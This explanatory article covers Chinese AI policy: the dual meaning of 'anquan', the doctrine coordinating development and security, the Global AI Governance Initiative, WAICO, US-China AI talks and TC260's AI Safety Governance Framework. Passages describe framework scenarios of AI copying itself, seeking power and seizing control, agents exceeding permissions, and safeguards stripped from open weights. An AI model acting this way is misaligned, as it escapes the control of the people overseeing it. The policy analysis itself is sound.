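# AI safety, development and security in China's official policy

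## How Chinese policy uses the words safety, security and development

Chinese policy on artificial intelligence (AI) seldom treats safety as a goal on its own. Laws, economic plans and leaders' speeches set it beside growth, public order and state security, often in the same sentence. The usual formula is "equal emphasis on development and security" (发展和安全并重). Xi Jinping, China's president and the head of its Communist Party, used it in July 2026 when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the same sentence he compared AI to a *qianlima*, the horse of Chinese legend that covers a thousand *li* in a day, and said that it should run both fast and steadily. *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”* (2026), a column in the Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, explains the comparison and reports that more than 600 million people in China already use generative AI.

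Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, so its pairing with development can puzzle people who know the subject from English. In English, "AI safety" usually means preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control, while "security" means protection against spies, hackers and hostile states. An official who pairs development with *anquan* may be ranking two goals, claiming that one leads to the other, or using one noun to cover several aims. To tell which, readers need to know some vocabulary, who is writing and what authority the writer has.

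### One word, two translations

Chinese readers mostly infer the meaning of *anquan* from context, but English translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and official translators have not always chosen the same word. In *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), the Chinese government offered to discuss "AI security governance" with other countries. In September 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures under the English title *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). Both "AI security governance" and "AI safety governance" translate back into Chinese as 人工智能安全治理.

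"Safety" suits TC260's framework, which covers risks such as unexplainable models and biased training data, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The diplomatic offer lists AI between biosecurity and outer space, along with nuclear war and terrorism, so "security" fits there. If the two English words were swapped, the framework would look like a defence paper and the diplomatic offer like an invitation to compare product tests.

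The phrase *anquan kekong* (安全可控), "safe and controllable", also differs in meaning between texts. Zhang (2026), *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a *People's Daily* essay of 1 December on how to build a safe and controllable AI system, uses it to mean that AI stays under human control. Yang (2026), *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, published in a Party theory journal, calls for a computing base that is *anquan zizhu kekong*, adding *zizhu*, "independent". Yang worries that China still depends on others for high-end training chips and that foreign companies dominate the main software frameworks. A chip can meet Yang's standard while running a model that nobody controls. Yang's *anquan* is therefore better translated as "secure", since "safe" would suggest a concern about accidents rather than import dependence.

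Some compounds can only be translated with "security", not "safety". One is "political security", which means the security of Communist Party rule, of the political system and of its ideology. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that AI forgeries threaten China's "political security, system security and ideological security", the finance site Jinrongjie reported in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

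In other cases both senses apply. *Economic Daily*'s *人工智能重塑网络安全治理格局* (2026), a report from the national cybersecurity week, deals partly with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves using the tools and permissions they are given. An attacker who takes over a company's agent can misuse its access to data and tools. This is a security breach for the company and a safety failure for any customer whose records the agent then scrambles. The report uses *anquan* throughout, which covers both senses.

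Chinese specialists do recognise the difference, although policy texts often leave it out. The blue book *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, separates AI *anquan* from the older fields of network and data *anquan*. It does so on the grounds that AI risks arise in more varied places, defences are still experimental and testing is harder.

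### Comprehensive national security

In 2014 Xi widened the meaning of security further with the concept of comprehensive national security (总体国家安全观), which extends national security beyond armies and spies to politics, the economy, society, technology and other fields. The Information Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, explained the concept at length in its May 2025 white paper *新时代的中国国家安全* ("China's National Security in the New Era").

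The white paper's chapter headings show an order of importance. They describe people's security as the purpose, put political security first, and call the Party's leadership over national security work absolute. A later chapter lists what this work supports, starting with the Party's ruling position and the socialist system, then people's sense of well-being, high-quality development and territorial integrity, and finally keeping "emerging fields" safe and reliable. AI fits most naturally under this last item. The preface, as translated in the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*, calls political security the "root" of national security and describes national security as serving high-quality development.

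Chinese policy gives equal emphasis to development and security, but not to every kind of security. A chatbot that invents medical advice and one that spreads a rumour about the leadership both raise a problem of *anquan*, but the rumour concerns political security, which the doctrine puts first.

In the official English version, the Chinese government (2025) also says it opposes "overstretching the concept of national security". This is a little surprising, since the text has such a long list of its own. In the rest of the sentence, the government rejects coercion and pressure in the name of security, which suggests that it had other governments in mind.

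### Coordinating development and security

The doctrine that joins the two goals is called "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). The Party plans both together because each supports the other. Writers use the term almost interchangeably with "equal emphasis". *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (Zou, 2026), a law professor's article on the legal protection of AI's growth, uses both in a single paragraph.

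Development supplies the means of security. Xiao Qian, a deputy dean at Tsinghua University's institute for the international governance of AI, said bluntly that in the age of AI, not developing is itself the greatest insecurity (Cao, 2026, *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱*). Cybersecurity shows how that might work. According to *Economic Daily*, defenders who have good models can search for software flaws automatically and pick out anomalies in masses of data, using much less labour and time. A country without such models would have to defend itself largely by hand or borrow someone else's models.

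Continued development, in turn, depends on security. Xiao argues that a serious AI accident would do direct damage and also weaken public confidence in AI products, which would hold back their use and the industry. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, adds that when rules are clear and stable, companies know where the limits are. Innovation is then less uncertain, so companies are more willing to invest and the public is more willing to use their products. The white paper makes the same point about the whole country. Its official English version calls national security the "cornerstone" of steady progress in modernization, while the Chinese uses the slightly weaker "important foundation".

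Both steps are plausible but have gaps. Development helps attackers as well as defenders, as the *Economic Daily* reporters themselves point out. More AI therefore brings more security only if it helps defenders more than attackers, and none of these writers shows that it does. The argument from trust gives companies a reason to prevent accidents that the public notices and traces back to AI, but much less reason to prevent harm that stays hidden. The *Qiushi* commentator concludes that the better the two goals are coordinated, the more room innovation has. It is hard to see what could count against this claim, since good coordination more or less means giving innovation more room.

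The title of a *People's Daily* essay of 16 June 2026, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), states the doctrine, roughly "escorting the high-quality development of AI with high-level security". The verb, 护航, is used for ships and aircraft that accompany a convoy, so the title implies that security serves development. The opening lines instead treat national security as the thing to protect and AI as a possible danger to it. They call AI a "key variable" that is redrawing the boundaries of national security, and quote Xi on the need to study and prevent AI's potential risks so as to protect the people's interests and national security. This suggests that development may go only as far as security allows. The doctrine includes both readings and does not settle which takes priority when they conflict.

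Zhang's December essay describes what such an escort would do. Zhang argues that safety and control are increasingly an important precondition of high-quality development. Risk enters at every stage, from data collection and training to deployment and maintenance, so Zhang wants controls throughout, until the model is retired. High-risk systems should have continuous monitoring, audit trails and a human who can step in. Developers should build safety into a product's architecture instead of adding it afterwards. Regulators should test high-risk uses strictly and control their entry to the market, and regulate low-risk uses in proportion to their risk. Together, these measures should give AI development a stable, transparent and predictable environment. Zhang does not estimate what the controls would cost or how much growth they would protect.

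### Four relations between the goals

When two goals support each other, how an official should divide a budget between them depends on the kind of support. Chinese texts contain at least four such relations, which English summaries tend to conflate.

One approach treats safety and development as a trade-off, in which more of one means less of the other. Zeng Yi, who researches AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, took this view of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in an interview with *People's Daily* (2026). Zeng argued that it is better to slow down slightly and lay a solid foundation of safety than to rush and put humanity in danger. *China Daily*'s *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview in English, with "Better slow than sorry" in the headline. Most official writing is milder. The *People's Daily* column looks for a "balance point" between technical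 breakthroughs and risk control that avoids both neglect and excessive restraint. *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (Yao, 2025), written for English readers, also uses the image of a balance. The word "balance" alone doesn't specify who decides how much weight each goal gets.

If safety is a precondition for development, development needs a certain level of safety, and safety beyond that level neither helps nor holds it back. Zhang's opening claim treats safety this way, and so does an argument by Wu Jiangxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which Ma (2026) reports in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*. Wu thinks that the country that spreads AI most efficiently through its economy will win the international race, and that AI must get past a "safety trust barrier" before it can be widely used. Ordinary users want to know how safe a system is before they dare to use it. Power companies,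 banks and government offices need to know how much damage a mistake would do and who would be liable. Regulators need a way to measure safety.

CAICT's image of a "safety core" inside a "development flywheel" seems to suggest a closer relation, but it also makes safety a precondition, because the industry can grow sustainably "only when" the core is in the flywheel. A precondition requires a minimum level of safety and gives no reason to exceed it. Where safety helps development by earning users' trust, that minimum may be even lower than it appears, because users who wrongly believe that a system is safe will buy it just as readily.

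A stronger claim is that the two goals are a joint product, meaning that one activity yields both, as sheep yield wool and mutton, and neither has to be given up for the other. China's cybersecurity industry offers an example. The company NSFOCUS sells an AI system for penetration testing, which attacks a client's network as a hacker would in order to find the holes first. The company earns money and the client becomes more secure. *Economic Daily* cites a forecast by the market researcher IDC that the Chinese cybersecurity market will grow from $11 billion in 2023 to $17.1 billion in 2028. Anyone who claims a joint product can be asked to name the activity and show both outputs, which is fairly easy here. But because this example concerns defence against attackers, it gives little support to the similar argument that some Western writers make about research that keeps advanced AI under control.

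The last relation is only a shared word. Near the end of the essay, Zhang writes that China should take part in global AI *anquan* governance and promote cooperation on *anquan* testing, provided that it protects its national *anquan*. An English translator would probably write "safety" twice and then "security". Zhang does not say here that testing models makes the state more secure, but the repeated noun makes the aims look like one. The title of a programme "for *anquan*" would not show whether it funds model testing, firewalls or the removal of political rumours.

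A single text can contain several of these relations. Zhang's text starts with a precondition and ends with a shared word. In between, it includes stricter rules for riskier systems, which are a form of weighing, and safety built into a product's design, which is close to a joint product.

### Who issues what, and how far it binds

A sentence about *anquan* serves a different purpose in a statute than in a newspaper. Seven kinds of text matter most for AI.

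| Kind of text | Who issues it | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress and its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, with an AI article since January 2026 | Binding; courts and regulators apply it |
| State Council opinions | The cabinet | "AI Plus" opinions, August 2025 | Direct ministries and local governments |
| Departmental rule | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), often with ministries | Interim measures on generative AI services | Binding on the companies it covers |
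| Judicial opinions | Supreme People's Court | Opinions on AI disputes, September 2026 | Guide judges in deciding cases |
| Ministries' opinions | CAC, planning commission, industry ministry | Opinions on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidance and a signal of coming rules |
| Standards and technical documents | TC260, under the CAC's guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework | Mostly voluntary, unless a law or rule requires them |
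| Speeches, initiatives, white papers, essays | Party leaders, foreign ministry, State Council Information Office, state security ministry | Xi's speech of July 2026 | No legal force; they set the wording |

The CAC is the main regulator of online content and generative AI, and it is as much a Party body as a state one. Wang Jingtao, who spoke at the cybersecurity week, is deputy head of both the state agency and the Party's central cyberspace office. The industry ministry oversees manufacturers and telecoms, and the planning commission handles the economic plans. The state security ministry is responsible for espionage and counter-espionage. Its minister's essay is not binding, but the ministry has investigative powers. The foreign ministry presents China's proposals abroad, including the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023.

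The new AI article of the Cybersecurity Law has high legal rank but little detail. Under the text Zou quotes, the state supports research on theory and algorithms, promotes computing power and training data, improves ethical norms, strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision, and promotes the healthy development of AI. The article gives companies no specific duty. The same revision raised the maximum fine for network operators to 10 million yuan, but that maximum applies to breaches of cybersecurity duties with especially serious consequences. According to Zou, the departmental rules on synthetic media and generative AI had already adopted equal emphasis, and the law then put into statute what had been scattered among them.

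The Supreme People's Court also adopted the formula pairing development with security in its opinions of 7 September 2026, which set out liability rules as well. People who suffer harm from AI must normally prove fault. A provider becomes liable if its system generates content that damages someone's reputation or privacy and it fails to act in time after that person notifies it. Zou defends the pairing on the grounds that pursuing development alone would leave face-swapping fraud unchecked, while pursuing security alone would hardly let customer-service bots and office assistants get started. Zou also denies that stricter always means safer, and expects the courts to work out case by case what terms such as "degree of autonomy" mean.

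TC260's framework has much lower legal status. Geopolitechs describes it as a toolbox rather than hard law, and suggests that the CAC, in no hurry to issue more binding rules after those on generative AI, kept its influence through the framework's yearly updates. Companies cannot be fined under the framework, but they may well follow it because voluntary measures can later become mandatory.

The texts rank differently by political weight than by legal force. Xi's speech has no legal force, yet Zhang calls his remarks there the "fundamental guidance" for the field, and commentators in *Qiushi* and *People's Daily* based whole articles on his one sentence about the horse. In the speech, which *People's Daily* (2026) printed the next day, Xi asked countries to make AI a force for "common prosperity" and "common security", a diplomatic version of the pairing of development and security. Officials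 who draft rules or standards will take their vocabulary from the speech. The scholars Zeng, Xiao and Wu speak for themselves, and a Party newspaper that prints their views shows that those views are acceptable but does not adopt them.

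## The Global AI Governance Initiative and China's diplomacy on AI

Much of what Xi told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced in October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the English text as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The proposal is about two pages long and has no signatories, deadlines or penalties, and most of its sentences use the word "should".

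Within days, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, sent the Initiative's text to the Secretary-General. In his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), he asked the UN to circulate it under five items of the General Assembly's agenda. Two of these concern technology for sustainable development, and the others concern information security, biological weapons and cybercrime, so China's diplomats placed the Initiative under both development and security.

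### What each clause asks for

The Initiative has three introductory paragraphs and eleven proposals. In the table, "safety" covers accidents, misuse and harm to individuals, while "access" covers access to the technology and the freedom to develop it.

| Proposal | What China asks for | Safety or access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI that serves people, with "social security" as a premise | Safety, as a condition of development |
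| 2 | Respect for other countries' sovereignty and laws | Neither; it protects states |
| 3 | Action against misuse by terrorists and criminals; prudence in military AI | Safety |
| 4 | Equal rights to develop AI, open source, no exclusive groups | Access |
| 5 | Testing by level of risk; human control | Safety |
| 6 | Privacy and data security | Safety |
| 7 | No discrimination in data, design or use | Safety, broadly understood |
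| 8 | Ethical review and clear responsibility | Safety, broadly understood |
| 9 | Decisions by consensus; risk assessments | Mostly procedure, with some safety |
| 10 | AI technology to prevent AI risks | Both |
| 11 | Help and a stronger voice for developing countries; talks on a UN body | Both, with access first |

Most of the proposals concern safety, but the demand for access is much more specific than most of the others, so counting proposals is a poor way to judge their emphasis.

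The Initiative's introduction calls on all countries to support "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" and then to "put equal emphasis on development and security". Chinese diplomats use the first phrase for relations between states, so the document first presents security as a matter of threats between governments and only later covers AI systems that malfunction.

"Social security" in the first proposal translates 社会安全, which means the safety or security of society, not pensions. Like the preconditions described earlier, this premise allows countries to pursue the benefits of AI as long as society stays secure. China does not define what would violate the condition. Mass fraud, sudden unemployment and a protest movement organised with chatbots could all qualify, and a government that prizes social stability would probably worry about the protest movement more than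 most Western safety researchers would.

The proposal on sovereignty fits neither category well. Under it, anyone who supplies AI to another country should strictly obey that country's laws, so an American chatbot in China would have to follow Chinese content rules. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". Some of this would protect the public, for instance from faked videos spread by a hostile state. But it sets no minimum standard, so a company could sell an untested model in a country without AI laws and still obey every local rule.

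The fourth proposal, the plainest demand for access, calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for American sanctions and export controls. These objections are aimed at the United States, though the proposal does not name it. The US government had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, the day the forum began.

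They also asked for AI technologies to be "available to the public under open-source terms", which is hard to reconcile with keeping AI away from terrorists and organised criminals. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model outside the developer's control. Open release gives poorer countries real access to AI but removes one means of controlling it, and the Initiative gives no guidance on how to weigh the two.

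The fifth proposal covers safety as Western researchers usually understand it. Under it, countries should promote a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk. Developers should make AI more explainable and predictable, keep it under human control, and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. China makes "R&D entities", meaning labs and companies, responsible for control. The proposal does not specify which humans should have control, how an inspector would check this, or what a lab should do with a model that fails.

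The Initiative calls for using AI to prevent AI risks. One model might screen another's outputs, for example. This proposal is meant to improve safety and also requires more AI, so it is the closest the Initiative comes to a joint product of safety and development. Like cyberdefence, it requires capable models, which also strengthens the case for access to them.

In the final proposal, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" about an international institution to govern AI, but does not specify the institution's powers. Most of the proposal concerns equal rights, representation and aid for developing countries. There is a decent safety argument for such aid, because a country with no AI specialists cannot test the models it imports, and China mentions the gap in "governance capacity" alongside the gap in AI. But in the ninth proposal China asks for "full respect for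 differences in policies and practices among countries", which a government could cite to reject almost any common rule.

### From the Initiative to Xi's speech in Shanghai

China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in July 2025, where Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. The early points of the thirteen-point plan cover innovation, industrial use, digital infrastructure and data. The tenth covers safety governance, including risk testing and sharing information about threats.

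A year later, in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) offered the conference four observations, in this order: openness and innovation-driven growth; risk and making AI "secure and controllable"; respect among civilizations; and global governance and help for the Global South. The order of points in a diplomatic speech is weak evidence of priority, but the pledges at the end of this one suggest the same priorities.

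Xi went further on risk than the Initiative had. He repeated almost word for word its 2023 requirement that AI stay "always under human control", but now tied it to laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Companies cannot provide all of these, so part of the duty now falls to governments. He also warned of "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), which correspond to the inherent and derivative risks in TC260's framework, the document that implements the Initiative within China. Near the end of the speech, in the Chinese text, Xi added that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must complete their measures against loss of control (防范失控), a phrase that does not appear in the Initiative. He did not describe the measures.

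The official English version obscures one of the central formulas. Xi said in Chinese that China has always placed equal emphasis on development and security, but the translators wrote that it "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". A foreign reader would take this as a statement about safety alone.

Xi also criticised "overstretching the national security concept" in the second observation, immediately after the point about human control. The Chinese government had used similar words in its 2025 white paper. Here Xi applied them to AI and added an objection to "placing one country's security over that of others". In 2023 the objection to barriers and monopolies was part of the proposal on equal rights to technology. By 2026 Xi had presented part of that objection as a security issue, so a government that accepts the whole observation accepts both human control and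 the case against export controls.

Xi then listed what China had done since 2023: a UN resolution on capacity building, a plan for capacity building, an international version of the domestic AI Plus programme, and the new organisation. All mainly concern the spread of AI, and he left out the 2025 Action Plan. His new pledges were 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI application centres with six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. MAZU, which uses AI to warn of storms, may well save lives, but it does not address the risks of AI itself.

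### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li's proposal had become a treaty the day before Xi spoke. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos, signed the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries, among them Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, China's state broadcaster reported. On 6 November, China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement (Xinhua's *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that China was the first to ratify and that there were now 38 founding members. Xinhua's report of the briefing shows that the organisation was still being set up.

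Under the agreement, WAICO should ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", but little of its planned work concerns safety. Xinhua set out three priorities in July. The first is to build capacity through training, technical cooperation and joint research. The second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, promote AI Plus and encourage open-source projects. The third is to support the UN and its development goals. The priorities do not include common safety tests, a register of incidents or limits on dangerous systems. Xinhua also said that membership would bring no "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. That promise should help WAICO recruit members, but WAICO will find it hard to stop a member from deploying a risky system.

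Accounts differ on how WAICO relates to the UN body that China wanted to discuss in 2023. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which summarises a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as part of a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. The second description is more accurate legally, since WAICO is an independent organisation with its own treaty, although its members promise to uphold the UN Charter.

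The first signatories came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, so they did not include the United States. Any agreement among WAICO's members on human control will not bind American labs.

### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

China has therefore had to raise human control with Washington directly. When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while President Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported. The two governments still agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to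 "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua does not report that Trump accepted this proposal. The only joint step in the account is an agreement to map out an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account mentions neither the incident channel nor the dialogue.

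The American account is more definite. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If Bessent is right, this is broader than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke at one point of "any" military decisions and at others only of major ones, and "involved" could mean anything from planning an attack to approving one that a machine recommends. On the public record, the Shenzhen meeting produced no document on AI, only an oral understanding on military AI that the American side alone has described.

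China gained nothing on access to advanced chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to restrict that access further, including to chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved afterwards. Bessent told CNBC that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Washington, like Beijing, was tying safety to national advantage, but it favoured restricting China's access to chips.

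### The Initiative and the case against export controls

Sceptics see this diplomacy mainly as a bid for influence. PYMNTS's *29 Nations Join China-Led World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from an American business news site, calls WAICO a significant step by Beijing to "institutionalize its influence" over the rules for new technologies. There is some support for the same criticism in the Initiative's text. If every government followed it, the United States would have to lift its chip controls, while China would have to do little that it was not already planning. The promise of equal rights for countries of any "social system" suited the audience at the Belt and Road Forum, where many of the countries represented had votes at the UN but little AI of their own. China's later pledges of training and equipment went largely to the same countries.

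The counterargument is that China committed itself to human control and risk assessment early. Xi announced the Initiative about two weeks before Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit. Its fifth proposal applies to Chinese labs as much as to American ones, and a government that only wanted an argument against export controls could have left it out. Xi also continued to bring up human control when it was inconvenient. He raised it with Trump in September, when Trump was resisting curbs, and again in Shenzhen.

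The critics have the better case about what China has done abroad since 2023, because most of the money and organising effort has gone into spreading AI, but they are less convincing about the Initiative's text. China can want both chips and human control, and a self-interested motive for one clause does not make another insincere. China's repeated calls for human control show that this is a settled position, though it is easy to hold as long as no lab has to prove that it meets the standard. The Initiative does not commit Beijing to delay or withdraw a Chinese model that fails to meet it.

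## The AI Safety Governance Framework and the rules for AI agents

The Initiative leaves open who should test AI systems and what should follow from a bad result. Within China, TC260 has tried to answer some of these questions in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has updated every September since 2024, during the national cybersecurity week. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. Its drafters included the data and technology centre of the CAC, the regulator that guided the work, according to the official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), an analysis of that version for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

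### From a risk to a countermeasure

Each version of the AI Safety Governance Framework starts with principles and then classifies the risks of AI. It proposes technical countermeasures for engineers to apply to AI systems, and governance measures for governments, companies and industry bodies. It also gives guidelines for people who build, run and use AI.

One of the application risks in Version 1.0 is that AI could help people without expertise to design or obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and several parts of the framework respond to it. TC260 asked developers to keep sensitive data from those fields out of their training sets and to get better at tracing what their systems are ultimately used for. Among the governance measures, it proposed a register of AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passes "a certain threshold", without giving a figure, and special requirements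 for particular users and uses. The guidelines then told developers to test their models regularly and write detailed reports. Together, these measures create work for data collectors, service providers and a government office.

The countermeasures do not always address the risks. Version 2.0 warns that terrorists might obtain weapons knowledge through retrieval, in which a system looks up outside documents while it answers. Clean training data does not prevent this. Sheehan and Singer also find the measures on open-source models "unsatisfying". Version 2.0 contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, warning that flaws in a base model spread to everything built on it and that criminals can more easily train malicious models. The countermeasure is to assess more carefully how the flaws spread. This may help honest companies that build on someone else's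 model, but it will not stop criminals who have already downloaded one.

Because the list is so long, the drafters also needed a way to prioritize the risks. Version 1.0 only called for AI systems to be graded. Version 2.0 has five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European project that follows Chinese standards. The level depends on what the system is for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. An assistant that tidies up meeting notes in one office would presumably rank near the bottom, while the same model would rank much higher if a power company used it to turn equipment on and off across a province.

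Version 3.0 keeps these three factors, which suit products on the market better than research. A very capable model that a lab uses only internally has few users and no public application, so two of the three factors could lower its grade. Yet a model that improves itself would probably appear first inside a lab.

Grades and countermeasures both depend on testing. Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, another of the drafting bodies, told state television that the tests should change as the technology does, and described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), which carries the television report, also lists the duties of each group. Government departments improve rules and standards and monitor risks. Companies carry the main responsibility and must build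 safety into every step from design to withdrawal. Industry associations collect cases and pass on news of incidents.

Much of this testing does not exist yet. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needs regular professional tests for polluted training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. A year earlier, Sheehan and Singer had written that the science of measuring AI risk is immature everywhere, and that China's system for evaluating the most advanced models lags behind the American one.

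The versions differ mainly in how finely they divide the risks and in where they put loss of control.

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent and application | Adds derivative risks, such as job losses | Same three, with separate headings for agents and robots |
| Grading | Asks for grades for AI systems | Five levels of risk | Keeps the same three factors |
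| Guidelines | By type of organisation or user | By stage of a system's life | By stage of a system's life |
| Loss of control | A future scenario under "ethical risks" | A governing principle, with circuit breakers | Also reported behaviour and a warning about self-improving AI |

Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, which seems fair. It also says version 1.0 includes all three classes of risk, but the text of 1.0 has only two.

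### A sentence with three priorities

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens its chapter on principles with one long sentence whose three clauses seem to set conflicting priorities. It gives development and security equal emphasis, then makes innovation in AI the "first priority" (第一要务), and then makes the prevention of safety risks the starting point and the goal (出发点和落脚点). Two goals cannot have equal weight if one of them comes first, and it is hard to see how innovation comes first if preventing risk is both the starting point and the goal.

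The clauses are easier to reconcile if read as set phrases. The Party has for decades called development its first priority in governing the country, so the drafters were probably applying a national ranking to AI. The Chinese for "starting point and goal" literally means the place one sets out from and the place where one's foot lands, and officials use it for the concern that should guide a piece of work throughout. The official English translation of version 1.0 uses "ultimate goal", which is rather stronger. On this reading, the state wants innovation most, and the framework's job is to deal with the risks. Equal emphasis then adds little beyond a reminder that neither goal may be abandoned.

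This makes the sentence coherent, but it still does not help an official decide a hard case. Suppose testers find that an agent for scheduling factory work sometimes exceeds its permissions. One official could quote the sentence to justify letting a few factories try the agent under supervision, because innovation comes first, while another could quote it to justify holding the agent back until the developer has fixed the fault, because policy starts from risk.

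The principles that follow it lean towards supervised trials. The first is to use regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under limited risk and regulators tolerate some errors and have them corrected. The second is that officials should grade risks and match their measures to the grade, so that timely prevention will "better" support innovation. But TC260 also sets a safety bottom line and asks for prompt measures against risks that cross it.

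Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, defended this approach in a television interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Wen thinks officials should tighten the measures when an innovation turns out to be risky and relax them when it does not, rather than look for a fixed balance point between safety and innovation. This is sensible and more definite than the governing sentence.

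Wen also argues that safety does not hold innovation back. The reason, given in the fuller Chinese text printed in Huaqiaowang's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), is that innovation without safety does more damage and so may not be truly effective innovation. This comes close to making the claim true by definition, because blocking harmful innovation then doesn't count as holding innovation back. But a slow test of a product that turns out to be harmless still delays the product and costs the developer money. Wen's own proposal to relax the measures for low-risk products makes sense only because safety measures have such drawbacks.

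The three competing clauses appear in the same order in version 1.0. The official announcement of version 2.0, in the translation by Geopolitechs, refers more loosely to balancing "technological innovation with governance practices", and China National Radio presents version 3.0 as continuing the approach of equal emphasis. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China weighed development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". The clause about the first priority supports their judgment about rhetoric.

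The 2024 sentence also included promises to safeguard "national sovereignty, security and development interests" and to protect the rights of citizens and organisations. The 2026 sentence drops both. It adds a promise to study consensus-based rules for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI, and a call for domestic and international governance to work together. The new wording seems easier for another government to sign, but the state has not given anything up, because national security still appears in the first principle.

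That may be deliberate. On international cooperation, version 1.0 supported a new institution within the United Nations framework and the study of an "AI safety governance alliance". In its fourth principle, version 3.0 names the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had launched two months earlier, as an authoritative and open platform. Sheehan and Singer thought that version 2.0 was mainly for readers at home, since TC260 released it at a domestic event and not at the UN meetings the following week. TC260 released version 3.0 at the same domestic event, but it now had an organisation it could use to offer the text abroad.

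### Loss of control, from scenario to reported behaviour

Version 1.0 lists loss of control last, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order. The heading places it "in the future". The scenario is an AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from humans. Self-awareness is an odd item to include, because a system could resist correction without it.

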